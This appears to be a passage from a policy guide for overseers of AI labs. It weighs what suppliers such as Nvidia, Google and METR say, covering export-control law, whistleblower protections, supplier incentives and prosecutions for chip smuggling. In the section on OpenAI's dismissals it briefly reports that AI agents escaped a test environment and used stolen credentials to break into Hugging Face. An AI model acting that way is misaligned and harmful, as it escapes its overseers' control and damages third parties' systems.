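Under the guidance, an exporter should look for "red flags", abnormal circumstances that suggest goods may be going to a forbidden user, use or destination. If there are none, the exporter can generally rely on what the customer tells it, but if there are any, it has to inquire. An exporter that goes ahead with the flags still unexplained runs the risk, in the words of the passage quoted in Warren's letter, "of having had 'knowledge' that would make your action a violation". Deliberately avoiding bad news is no defence, and officials may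 treat it as an aggravating factor when setting a penalty.

Suppose a reseller orders 8,000 chips and lists a small office as the place they will run. The chipmaker asks which data centre will house them, and the reseller will not say. If the chipmaker ships them anyway and they end up with a barred buyer, it could have trouble defending itself on the grounds that nobody told it where they were going. Under the guidance, the safer courses are to drop the sale or take the facts to the Bureau.

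Such a report normally stays confidential, so an overseer outside government may never learn that a chipmaker filed one. The duty also covers only where chips go and who uses them. It does not require Nvidia to tell anyone that a US lab is running an unsafe model.

The knowledge rule makes public denials harder to interpret, because a company that records a suspicion also creates evidence of what it knew. Warren asked what records Nvidia's audit committee had received to support executives' public claims of "no evidence" of diversion. The same question is worth asking any supplier that says it has found nothing.

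### Whistleblower protection for suppliers' workers

Whistleblower laws mainly protect individuals from retaliation, such as dismissal, for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing. Most were written for employees, but many people who see inside a lab work for somebody else, so it matters a great deal whether a law also covers contractors and suppliers' staff.

#### California

California's *SB 53*, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish information about risk and report serious incidents to the state. It also bars them from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a catastrophic risk, or signing contracts that prevent such reports. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* gives the definitions in force since January 2026. A covered employee is "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents",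 and a catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research group LawAI, explains that the law does not cover contractors. A contractor who works full time for one lab over a long period might persuade a court to treat them as an employee. LawAI also finds that evaluation providers get no protection from retaliation, even if they help with a government investigation. The drafters chose to leave these groups out. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed eligibility.

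The definition does not specify whose employee the person must be. A METR researcher who assesses risk inside OpenAI could argue that it includes them. The argument looks weak, because other provisions are written as if covered employees work for the developer. For example, the developer must post notices of covered employees' rights in its workplaces and give those employees an internal channel for anonymous reports.

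California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, bars employers from punishing an employee who reports a suspected breach of law to a government agency. In *McVeigh v. Recology San Francisco* (2013), a state appeal court held that this includes breaches by third parties. So a Californian data vendor may not fire an employee for reporting that a lab has broken SB 53. The law does not stop the lab from taking its business elsewhere, and it does not cover the vendor's freelancers.

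Anyone who does qualify should choose carefully whom to report to. SB 53 protects a covered employee's report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. LawAI notes that the law does not explicitly protect going public, even when danger is imminent. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, although a worker can also sue. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

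#### The European Union

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects many more people, including employees, the self-employed, volunteers and anyone working under the supervision of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers, provided they learned of the breach they report through their work. From 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act extends the Directive to breaches of that Act. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, opened an online channel for reports in November 2025.

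Suppose an engineer at a cloud host in Dublin sees a lab train a model with 3 × 10^25 operations. The AI Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations and requires its developer to notify the European Commission. If the engineer has reasonable grounds to believe that the lab has not notified the Commission, they can report the lab. An NDA cannot take away this right, and the engineer is not liable for revealing confidential facts if they reasonably believed this was necessary to expose the breach.

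The Directive also protects the organisation the whistleblower works for, which here is the supplier, and the retaliation it forbids includes cancelling a contract for goods or services early. If the lab cancelled the host's contract because of the engineer's report, the host could argue that the cancellation was unlawful. Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 offers anything similar.

The Directive works through the national laws of member states, so a worker employed in California by a Californian vendor probably could not rely on it. It protects reports of breaches, so a worker who reports that a lab is doing something legal but reckless may have no protection. Someone who wants to go public generally has to report to the authorities first and wait for a response, unless there is an imminent danger to the public or a risk of retaliation.

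#### The US federal bill

Six U.S. senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025. Its definition of a "covered individual" includes current and former employees and independent contractors, so a freelance grader at a data vendor would qualify. It is less clear whether the Act covers a supplier's employees. For example, an evaluator from METR embedded in a lab is METR's employee, and METR has the contract with the lab.

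AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) would close this gap by covering everyone who has access to a system under a written agreement. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, also wants the bill to stop employers from using confidentiality agreements to impede reports. It modeled this proposal on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 21F-17, which already forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible breach of securities law to the Commission. A supplier's worker who believes that a listed company has misled investors about safety can therefore report it to the Commission now, whatever the terms of their NDA.

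The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has not become law. PolicySoup's tracking page lists it as still with the Senate committee that received it in May 2025. A separate House discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, has a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers.

| Who is protected? | California's SB 53 | EU Directive, for breaches of the AI Act | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
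|---|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | In force | In force since 2 August 2026 | Senate bill, in committee |
| A lab's own employees | Yes, most fully if they handle critical safety risks | Yes | Yes |
| Independent contractors | No | Yes | Yes |
| A supplier's employees | Not against the lab, though general state law restrains their own employer | Yes | Unclear against the lab |

Labs can also require some protection by contract. A group of US senators noted in their *Letter to OpenAI* that OpenAI's supplier code of conduct requires non-retaliation policies and whistleblower channels. These may help a grader who wants to complain about the vendor, but the complaint can end up with the vendor's own management, which depends on the lab's business.

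### METR's rule against talking about labs

Evaluation contractors add their own rules to those in their contracts. METR has published an outline of its confidentiality policy as of 17 February 2026, which shows in detail how an organisation with access to rival labs controls what its staff say.

The policy sorts information into six levels, from public to siloed within METR. Staff label documents and chat channels with the level so that nobody has to remember it. At the most restricted level, only the researchers working on an evaluation may know which developer's model they are testing, what it can do and when the tests will happen. They refer to the developer by an animal codename, as in "playful-panda lab", even with colleagues who know which developer it is.

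METR also tells staff not to comment on labs based on non-public information. They can make specific points that public evidence supports, such as that one lab's safety policy lacks a component METR recommends, or that METR found one lab's model better than another's at general autonomy tasks. But unless METR is making an official statement, they should avoid blanket remarks, such as saying that no lab is close to managing a particular task.

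Unfortunately, that remark is often what an overseer most wants to hear or see contradicted. Suppose a legislator is deciding how urgently to act on AI-assisted hacking. A METR researcher who had tested unreleased models from three labs might be one of the few people able to say whether any of those models was close to being able to break into a power company unaided. The researcher can't tell the legislator informally. METR could make an official statement, but if it relied on confidential tests, it would still have to respect the labs' access agreements.

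METR describes these measures as a way to protect the access and information it receives. Without them, labs would probably give it little, because even a vague comparison between labs can be valuable to a competitor. A lab that learned it was well ahead might decide it could take its time, and one that learned it was behind might hurry.

The rule has to cover harmless remarks as well. If a researcher said in March that no lab was close to some ability and declined to repeat it in June, listeners would guess that something had changed. METR warns staff that even confirming they lack access to something can reveal information by exclusion. It also warns them against forecasting in public prediction markets on subjects they may have inside knowledge about. New recruits practise with mock questioning.

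If the policy works, METR staff are equally likely to decline to comment whether or not a lab is close. A refusal therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change an overseer's view. The same is true of any supplier that always refuses to discuss its customers.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluation contractor also depends on what a lab's employees feel free to tell it. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published its report in late August. About a month later OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

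The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers. It reported that they had allegedly shared confidential company information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). OpenAI said at the time that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

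The researchers replied on 8 October with a four-page letter and separate posts. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the investigation. He wrote that OpenAI had told him, verbally and never in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, and added, "Talking to METR was my job." The researchers maintain in the letter that Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Wang gave a different reason for her dismissal, writing that OpenAI had accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked.

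All three denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They also denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model to The Information, a technology news site. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

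Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. OpenAI has not published its evidence, and it may have good reasons not to discuss individual employees. A company can also legitimately object to how someone shared information, even if sharing some information was part of their job. But Korbak's account, if accurate, suggests that even an employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator may not know how much he can safely say.

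SB 53 would probably not have protected the researchers' conversations with METR. The researchers may well have been covered employees, but METR is not on the list of protected recipients because it is neither a government authority nor a part of OpenAI with power to investigate. Their position would have been much stronger if they had taken a qualifying concern to the state attorney general. If they could then show that reporting it contributed to their dismissal, SB 53 would have required OpenAI to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway.

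The three worried that OpenAI might use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to restrict what outside auditors could see. OpenAI kept working with METR, and in November named it among its first embedded assessors. It is harder to know whether OpenAI's staff now speak less freely to assessors. An overseer reading an embedded evaluator's report should ask whether employees could talk to the evaluator without a manager's approval, and whether they had written assurance that the lab would not punish them for it.

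## Identify what a supplier gains by speaking or keeping silent

A supplier that can see a problem and may lawfully report it also needs a reason to do so. Its revenue, investments, AI models and dealings with governments all affect what it gains by speaking, and they often give it conflicting incentives. Amazon, for example, gains as a shareholder when people trust Anthropic, but it also sells models that compete with Anthropic's.

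### Revenue

Suppliers that depend on orders from a few labs have reason to keep quiet about anything that would embarrass those labs. They also have reason to exaggerate demand, since investors like to see a full order book. The share of revenue that comes from a few customers roughly indicates how strong these pressures are.

Nvidia reported that one direct customer provided 16% of its $96.2 billion revenue in the quarter to 26 July 2026, or about $15 billion. Over the half-year, three direct customers provided 16%, 15% and 13%. Nvidia does not name them (EconoTimes, *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales*, 2026). They may not be labs or even cloud hosts, because Nvidia counts anyone who buys from it directly, including distributors and the manufacturers that build servers for others. Nvidia's breakdown by type of customer is more helpful. It made $48.7 billion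 of that quarter's sales to "hyperscale" customers, the largest cloud and internet companies, so about half its revenue depends on the spending plans of a small group.

Some hosts depend heavily on one customer. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion backlog of commercial contracts. Microsoft provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, according to CoreWeave's 2025 prospectus.

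Most data vendors are private companies and don't publish how much of their revenue comes from each customer. Appen, a listed Australian vendor, is an exception. Google provided about $83 million of Appen's $273 million revenue in 2023, and ended the contract in January 2024. A vendor that could lose 30% of its sales if one customer left would hesitate to tell a regulator what that customer had ordered.

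### Shares, loans and guarantees

A shareholder profits when a lab's value rises, so it has reason to publicise growth and play down trouble. Several suppliers now own large stakes in the labs they serve. Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (2026) takes the two companies' holdings from Anthropic's final prospectus. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) lists the suppliers that agreed to buy another $26 billion of Anthropic's shares when it went public, which also included AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC. The table also shows the main stakes in OpenAI, taken from the companies' own announcements.

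| Supplier | Lab | Stake | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.6%, worth about $161 billion at the offer price; about $18 billion invested | November 2026 |
| Google | Anthropic | 13.4%, worth about $147 billion at the offer price; about $33 billion invested | November 2026 |
| Nvidia | Anthropic | $10 billion of shares bought at the public offering | November 2026 |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | Part of the same $26 billion purchase | November 2026 |
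| Microsoft | OpenAI | About 27%, before later funding rounds | October 2025 |
| Nvidia | OpenAI | $30 billion investment announced | February 2026 |
| Amazon | OpenAI | Up to $50 billion announced, partly conditional | February 2026 |

These stakes affect the suppliers' results. Between January and September 2026, Amazon's private investments, chiefly its Anthropic shares, gained $62.9 billion in value, according to Lichtenberg. In the first half of its financial year, Nvidia made $23.7 billion from shares in other companies, about a sixth of its pre-tax income. Bad news about a lab could therefore reduce a supplier's profits even if the lab kept paying all its bills.

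A supplier with a stake in a lab may have no control over it. Amazon and Google hold a non-voting class of Anthropic stock, which Anthropic says in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is held mainly by "strategic business partners". An overseer should not assume that Amazon and Google know what Anthropic's board knows.

Lenders care more about whether a lab can repay them than about its growth, and they have reason to stay silent about anything that might scare away the lab's other funders. Broadcom sells Anthropic computing equipment and has offered to lend it money to help pay for the equipment. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the interest compounds instead of being due in cash, so Broadcom would have to wait for its return. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) adds that Broadcom bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's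 stock on 20 November, which made it a supplier, potential lender and shareholder at once.

In August 2026 Nvidia went further for OpenAI, agreeing to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for an OpenAI data-centre site in Ohio. In return, the site will use Nvidia's equipment almost exclusively. Nvidia may have to pay if OpenAI's affiliate defaults, but the guarantees end early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. Nvidia therefore has a direct financial interest in what credit analysts think of OpenAI.

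Nvidia may soon have a second reason to stay silent. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's November filing, reports that Nvidia has agreed to acquire Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents broke into in July. If the purchase goes through, Nvidia will own Hugging Face's records of the break-in while guaranteeing OpenAI's leases.

### Rivalry

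A host that builds its own models has reason to expose its competitors' failings and conceal its own. Google has Gemini, Amazon has Nova, and SpaceX owns the AI lab xAI, which Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) names as a rival of Anthropic. Nvidia also develops open models.

Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are "investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors" and may put their own computing needs first. So if Google told a regulator that it had no spare chips for Anthropic's safety tests, the regulator should consider whether Google was keeping them for Gemini, which uses the same chips. The three companies also learn about Anthropic's prices because, according to Lichtenberg, customers bought about 44% of Anthropic's services through their cloud marketplaces in the first nine months of 2026.

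A host still takes a risk if it openly attacks a customer, because other customers would wonder whether they were next. Rivalry is more likely to affect what information a host volunteers and which rules it supports. For instance, a host with its own chips and data centres might favour reporting duties that apply only to labs that rent computing from someone else.

Sometimes a rival discloses a useful fact for ordinary business reasons. The State of AI reports that Anthropic has committed to paying SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month for computing through 2029. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* says the public learned of Anthropic's largest known contract from a competitor's listing document. The competitor was evidently SpaceX. A company selling shares has reason to announce a customer of that size, so the disclosure was self-serving, but it is much easier to believe than a claim made at a conference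 because it came in a legal filing.

### Politics

Chipmakers need government permission to sell their best chips to some countries. Nvidia's November 2026 revenue forecast assumed it would sell no data-centre processors in China, so a licence to sell them there would bring in revenue beyond the forecast. Nvidia gains if officials believe export controls are failing because Chinese makers such as Huawei will supply the chips instead. It also gains if they believe its chips are not reaching barred buyers, because officials who thought otherwise might refuse licences or demand stricter tracking.

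Nvidia's claims that the controls are failing and that it has no evidence of diversion are awkward to make together, since widespread smuggling would be some of the best evidence that the controls are failing. If its executives cared only about showing that the controls don't work, they would have reason to publicise smuggling. Saying that they have no evidence of it suits a company that wants both fewer controls and less scrutiny. Either claim could still be true. But Nvidia would be speaking against its own interest if it admitted that a named reseller had diverted thousands of chips, or that Chinese labs had fallen behind for lack of its products.

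An overseer should read remarks about export controls by a chipmaker's chief executive partly as lobbying, even when they appear in an interview about technology. Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, had been its main channel to Washington and Beijing, according to the industry analyst Nick Patience. Patience also notes that the Justice Department is still investigating Megaspeed, an Asian cloud company that bought Nvidia's chips. During the investigation, Nvidia has a legal as well as a commercial reason to choose its words carefully.

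### Ties between evaluators and labs

Evaluation contractors handle much smaller sums, and their ties to labs are subtler. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues warn that organisations that depend on labs for steady work may produce favourable assessments to please them. An evaluator can do this without lying. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 3 attempts out of 50, and only with a hint. Honest evaluators could describe this as an early warning or as a failure to do the task. An evaluator who hopes to test the lab's next model has some reason to choose the milder description.

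A supplier that takes no money from a lab can still feel pressure to avoid criticizing it. METR's practice has been to take no payment from labs for its evaluations, though it has used free computing credits from them. The credits matter because a thorough test can require running a model thousands of times. Continued access matters more, because METR cannot do its central work unless labs show it their unreleased models. A lab could therefore punish METR for a harsh report by withholding credits or access.

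People also move between the labs and the organisations that test them. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. An evaluator who might apply to a lab, or whose friends work there, may be slower to assume the worst about it. These friendships can also help an overseer, because staff may tell someone they trust about a problem they would never put in writing for a stranger.

Contractors that sell other services have more to lose. Accenture supplies embedded evaluators to Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group to help large companies adopt Claude, and Accenture planned to train about 30,000 of its staff for the work. A damaging finding about Claude could hurt Accenture's consulting sales, whatever the terms of the evaluation. Scale AI, in which Meta bought a large stake in 2025, has published rankings of models while selling training data to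 labs. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, sells tools for studying how models work internally and has Anthropic as an investor. Anthropic's stake is small, but it would give Goodfire a financial reason to report harshly on OpenAI.

Refusing lab money can also bias an evaluator towards alarm. Many donors to AI safety organisations give because they think the risks are severe, and an evaluator that kept finding little danger might struggle to raise its next grant. Any contractor, paid or unpaid, would gain influence if a law required outside testing, so saying that labs need more of it serves the contractor's own interests, even if it is right.

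Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that governments develop some evaluations themselves or fund others to do so, and that public bodies play a larger part where both labs and contractors have poor incentives. They acknowledge that government work can be slow and expensive, and that a body that gives grants at arm's length has less control over quality. Public money would make an evaluator less dependent on labs for income, but the evaluator would still need the labs' permission, or a legal right, to see their models.

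### A four-step check

An overseer can check a supplier's incentives before looking for other evidence:

1. Name the claim precisely. "The lab is responsible" is too vague to test, while "the lab did not exceed 10^26 operations on our chips in October" is specific enough.
2. List who profits if people believe it. Include the division and the executive behind the statement as well as the company.
3. Ask whether the supplier would say it if it were false. Consider what it would gain, how easily someone could catch it and what the penalty would be.
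4. Ask what it leaves out, such as other suppliers, other dates, other models and places where nobody looked.

Google is a good test case because it is Anthropic's host, chip supplier, reseller, shareholder and competitor. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity.

Suppose Google announces that it has found no breach of its security rules by Anthropic. If people believe it, Google profits as a shareholder, as a reseller of Claude and as a host whose own security is also in question. Google's interest in promoting Gemini gives it a reason not to help Anthropic, but probably a weak one, since the announcement also advertises Google's cloud. Google could easily make the same announcement if its checks were poor, because they would have found no breach either. The announcement also covers only Google's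 rules and machines, which leaves out everything Anthropic does on computers belonging to Amazon, CoreWeave and SpaceX. An overseer should give it little weight without knowing what Google looked for.

Now suppose Google tells a regulator in confidence that Anthropic used 60,000 Google chips for an undeclared training run. Google's Gemini might gain if the regulator delayed Anthropic's next model. But if the news got out and Anthropic's shares fell by 5%, Google would lose about $7 billion on paper, and its other cloud customers would worry about their own secrets. Google would be unlikely to invent the story, especially since the regulator could ask for the billing records. The report is therefore much stronger evidence than the announcement, and closer to a statement against interest.

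A source's incentives can depend on which part of Google they work for. A Gemini sales manager who tells a journalist that Anthropic cuts corners may have no reason to care about the value of Google's shares in Anthropic. Even an accurate report from Google about Anthropic would not cover Gemini, which Google trains on its own machines with no outside host to count the hours. The regulator should therefore ask Google for the same figures about itself.

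### Do many customers make a supplier independent?

Suppliers can answer that this exaggerates their dependence. A company with many customers can do without any one of them, particularly when computing power is scarce and someone else will rent the chips. It also has a reason not to lie, because investors and customers would stop trusting it.

The figures support part of this argument. Nvidia's two largest direct customers provided 23% and 16% of its revenue in the quarter to July 2025. A year later only one provided as much as 16%. Labs may also depend on their suppliers more than the suppliers depend on them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue, the direct expense of providing its services, went to Microsoft. Anthropic could not easily punish Google or Amazon by leaving, because its minimum payments to them run until 2033 and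 2036.

For other suppliers the argument is much weaker. Losing a customer that accounts for 45% of its backlog would hurt Microsoft, and Appen had many customers but still relied on Google for 30% of its revenue. Even a lab that cannot leave a supplier can place its next order elsewhere. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more. The minimum payments to Google and Amazon make up less than a third of that total, so both still have a great deal of business to compete for.

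A supplier that sells to many labs still depends on the industry as a whole. Nvidia could survive the failure of one lab, but it would suffer badly if governments slowed data centre construction everywhere. It may therefore be fairly reliable on whether one lab is ahead of another, but much less reliable on whether AI development in general is dangerous or whether demand will last.

Another problem with the reputation argument is that suppliers have to satisfy different audiences. Investors want accurate figures, while labs want discretion. A host that reported a customer's safety failure would improve its standing with the public but damage it with its customers. Punishment for inaccurate statements can also be slow. Investors sued Nvidia in 2018, alleging that it had misled them about how much demand for its chips came from cryptocurrency miners. According to Nvidia, the court did not certify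 the case as a class action until March 2026, and the allegations remain unresolved.

Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron, had thousands of clients, and its reputation was its main asset. Enron paid it $52 million in 2000, less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue, but that client was a large part of the careers of the partners who handled it. Andersen approved accounts that hid Enron's losses, and the scandal destroyed the firm. Similarly, a host may earn only 2% of its revenue from a lab while the manager who deals with that lab earns most of their bonus from it. An overseer who relies on that manager's word should find out how the host pays the manager, and ask for the records from someone whose pay does not depend on the lab.

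## Check the track record of chipmakers and cloud hosts

A supplier's incentives give an overseer reason to doubt it, and its past statements help show whether it deserves that doubt. An overseer can judge an old statement fairly by asking what exactly the supplier claimed, what it could have known at the time, what it stood to gain and what came out afterwards. A claim that looks absurd after an indictment may have been reasonable given the evidence a year earlier.

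### Nvidia's denials of diversion

On 17 May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Bloomberg in Taipei, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." He said that Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems, at nearly two tons, are too heavy for anyone to carry off, and that customers police themselves because they want to keep buying from Nvidia. Warren's June 2026 letter from the Senate Banking Committee cites a Bloomberg video interview dated 20 November 2025, whose headline attributes to Huang the claim that no chips are being diverted overseas.

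The scope of the May statement isn't entirely clear. Tom's Hardware's *There’s no evidence of any AI chip diversion* (2025) presents the statement as being about Grace Blackwell chips in particular, and the prosecutions below mostly concern other products. But Huang said "any AI chip", and officials deciding on export rules would naturally have taken him at his word.

#### The prosecutions

Three US cases overlap with the period when these statements were made, and a Taiwanese case came later. Of the claims in the table, only those admitted in guilty pleas have been established in court.

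| Case | Main allegation | Charges announced | Pleas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 400 A100 chips sent to China between October 2024 and January 2025 | November 2025 | None listed; four people charged |
| Texas | At least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips exported, or nearly exported, between October 2024 and May 2025 | December 2025 | One man and his company guilty; two men not guilty |
| Super Micro | At least $510 million of servers sent to China between late April and mid-May 2025 | March 2026 | One man guilty; one not guilty; one a fugitive when charged |
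| Taiwan | 74 servers with B300 chips sent to China | August 2026 | None listed; nine people charged |

The firmest case is the one in Texas, where Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. They had falsified shipping papers and received more than $50 million in transfers from China. The Wire China reports that the two other men charged, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, pleaded not guilty and face a jury trial. So at least one smuggling operation was running when Huang spoke in May, and Hsu had already pleaded guilty when Bloomberg posted the November interview. But the court papers were still sealed then, so Huang may not have known about them.

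Huang had less excuse for missing the Florida case. Police arrested the defendants on 19 November 2025, and prosecutors announced the charges the next day. The Bloomberg video is also dated that day, though Huang may have recorded the interview before he heard the news. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) says that the defendants bought chips through Janford Realtor, a company that never handled any property, and that law enforcement stopped two further shipments.

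The case involving Super Micro, which builds servers around Nvidia's chips, is much larger. Prosecutors allege that its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw and two others arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. They say a logistics firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* dates $510 million of the shipments to the weeks just before Huang's first denial. If the allegations are right, the servers' weight, which Huang had cited, did not prevent smuggling, because they were moved by ordinary freight.

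Ting-Wei Sun, whom prosecutors call the scheme's "fixer", pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw denies the charges. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which cut ties with all three men. On 8 December, prosecutors added a fourth defendant, Shuwei Shao, and alleged that the group had acted partly for Megaspeed and its customers, according to the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). The allegations now involve a company that was one of Nvidia's largest customers in Southeast Asia.

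#### What Nvidia could have known

Much of this could have happened without Nvidia noticing. In the Super Micro case, Nvidia sold chips to a server maker, which sold servers to the company accused of sending them on. Prosecutors say the conspirators staged thousands of non-working replica servers in warehouses to fool Super Micro's compliance team. Before a US government inspection, a surveillance camera recorded Sun and a broker preparing replicas, using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers between boxes. If inspectors could be deceived on site, Nvidia's sales records would have been little help. The $510 million was also only about 1% of Nvidia's $44 billion revenue in the quarter to April 2025.

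But Huang said there was no evidence, not that Nvidia was unable to tell, and some evidence did exist. Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren wrote to the Commerce Department in March 2026 that reporting available at the time had contradicted him. Their letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), lists an investigation in Singapore, a rise of more than 3,000% in Malaysia's imports of AI chips within a year, and Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with hard drives.

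The evidence that Nvidia chips were diverted to China varies in strength. Malaysia was building data centres, which would raise imports for lawful reasons. Engineers who take their data to Malaysia presumably want to use chips there, which may defeat the purpose of the export controls but doesn't involve moving a chip to China. The Singapore investigation was much harder to dismiss. Prosecutors there had charged three men with fraud in February 2025, alleging that they misled server suppliers about where the equipment would end up. Nobody had proved that Nvidia chips had reached China by this route, so Huang could truthfully have called the matter unproven.

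The senators also point out that Huang was lobbying against export restrictions when he spoke. An overseer in May 2025 could have seen that Nvidia would benefit from a denial and knew little about where its chips went after the first sale. Suppose, with invented figures, that Huang was 95% likely to make the statement if there was no serious smuggling and 85% likely if there was. An official who had thought serious smuggling was 50% likely should then have lowered that estimate to about 47%.

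#### Nvidia's replies

Nvidia's later answers are more careful. In May 2026 a spokesperson said that the company's due diligence had led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers and that Nvidia does not service or support diverted systems (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). In July the company called smuggling a "nonstarter", again citing the lack of support, and said that it sells mainly to well-known partners who help it comply with the rules.

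The point about support is fair, because large systems break down often and their owners need help. Lack of support makes smuggled chips less valuable, but buyers kept paying for them. The claim about prosecutions appears to conflict with Huang's denial only if Nvidia was already helping investigators before November 2025, because it would then have had evidence of at least attempted diversion when he said none was taking place. An overseer with access to Nvidia's staff should ask when the company made its first referral.

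Nvidia has also acted. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal* reports that in July 2026 the company drew up a list of approved buyers and sent staff to inspect customers' data centres, at the White House's urging. Before the Computex trade show that year, Huang publicly told Super Micro to tighten its export compliance, which Techstrong.it (2026) calls a rare rebuke of a major partner. These steps are hard to reconcile with a belief that diversion doesn't happen. Huang will probably keep making such statements for the company, since Nvidia reinstated him eleven days after he resigned in November.

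Suppliers' checks sometimes work. In one US case, according to court records, an order was placed in October 2023 for 750 servers worth $170 million, supposedly for a buyer in Thailand. Most of the servers contained controlled chips. Gerut reports that an unnamed company's compliance controls stopped the order. The public learned of it from prosecutors more than two years later.

Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people on 24 August 2026, including a manager at Nvidia whom they identify only as Chang. They call him the "key figure" who authorised the release of the B300 chips, according to the Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). They also say that company staff must check the client's site when an order exceeds eight high-end servers. If the charges are true, someone at Nvidia knew much more than its chief executive was saying, or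 was at least in a position to find out. Nvidia promised to work with the authorities, who have not accused the company itself. Two former Super Micro employees are also among the nine, and Super Micro said that its own cooperation led to the arrests.

An executive who sincerely says "we have no evidence" can therefore be wrong, because an employee may be hiding it. Warren asked in her letter whether Nvidia's audit committee had commissioned any independent evaluation of the company's export controls, and set a deadline of 18 June 2026 for a reply. Such an evaluation would be better evidence than another assurance from Huang if the evaluators could interview sales staff and inspect sites without warning.

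#### A short-seller's estimate

Nvidia's critics can have financial interests too. In May 2026 Culper Research alleged that China still accounted for more than 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue in its 2026 financial year, through smuggling and through intermediaries in Southeast Asia. Culper is a short-seller, which bets that companies' shares will fall, so it profits if investors believe such a report. Warren's letter contrasts this estimate with Huang's remark in April 2026 that Nvidia's market share in China had "dropped to zero".

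Both could be roughly right, because they may be counting different things. Nvidia might sell almost nothing directly to China while Chinese companies rent large numbers of its chips in Malaysia, which can be lawful. Culper's figure combines that business with smuggling, so it isn't an estimate of illegal exports alone. Culper's report is most useful as a list of companies and shipments to look into.

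### TSMC's report about a Huawei chip

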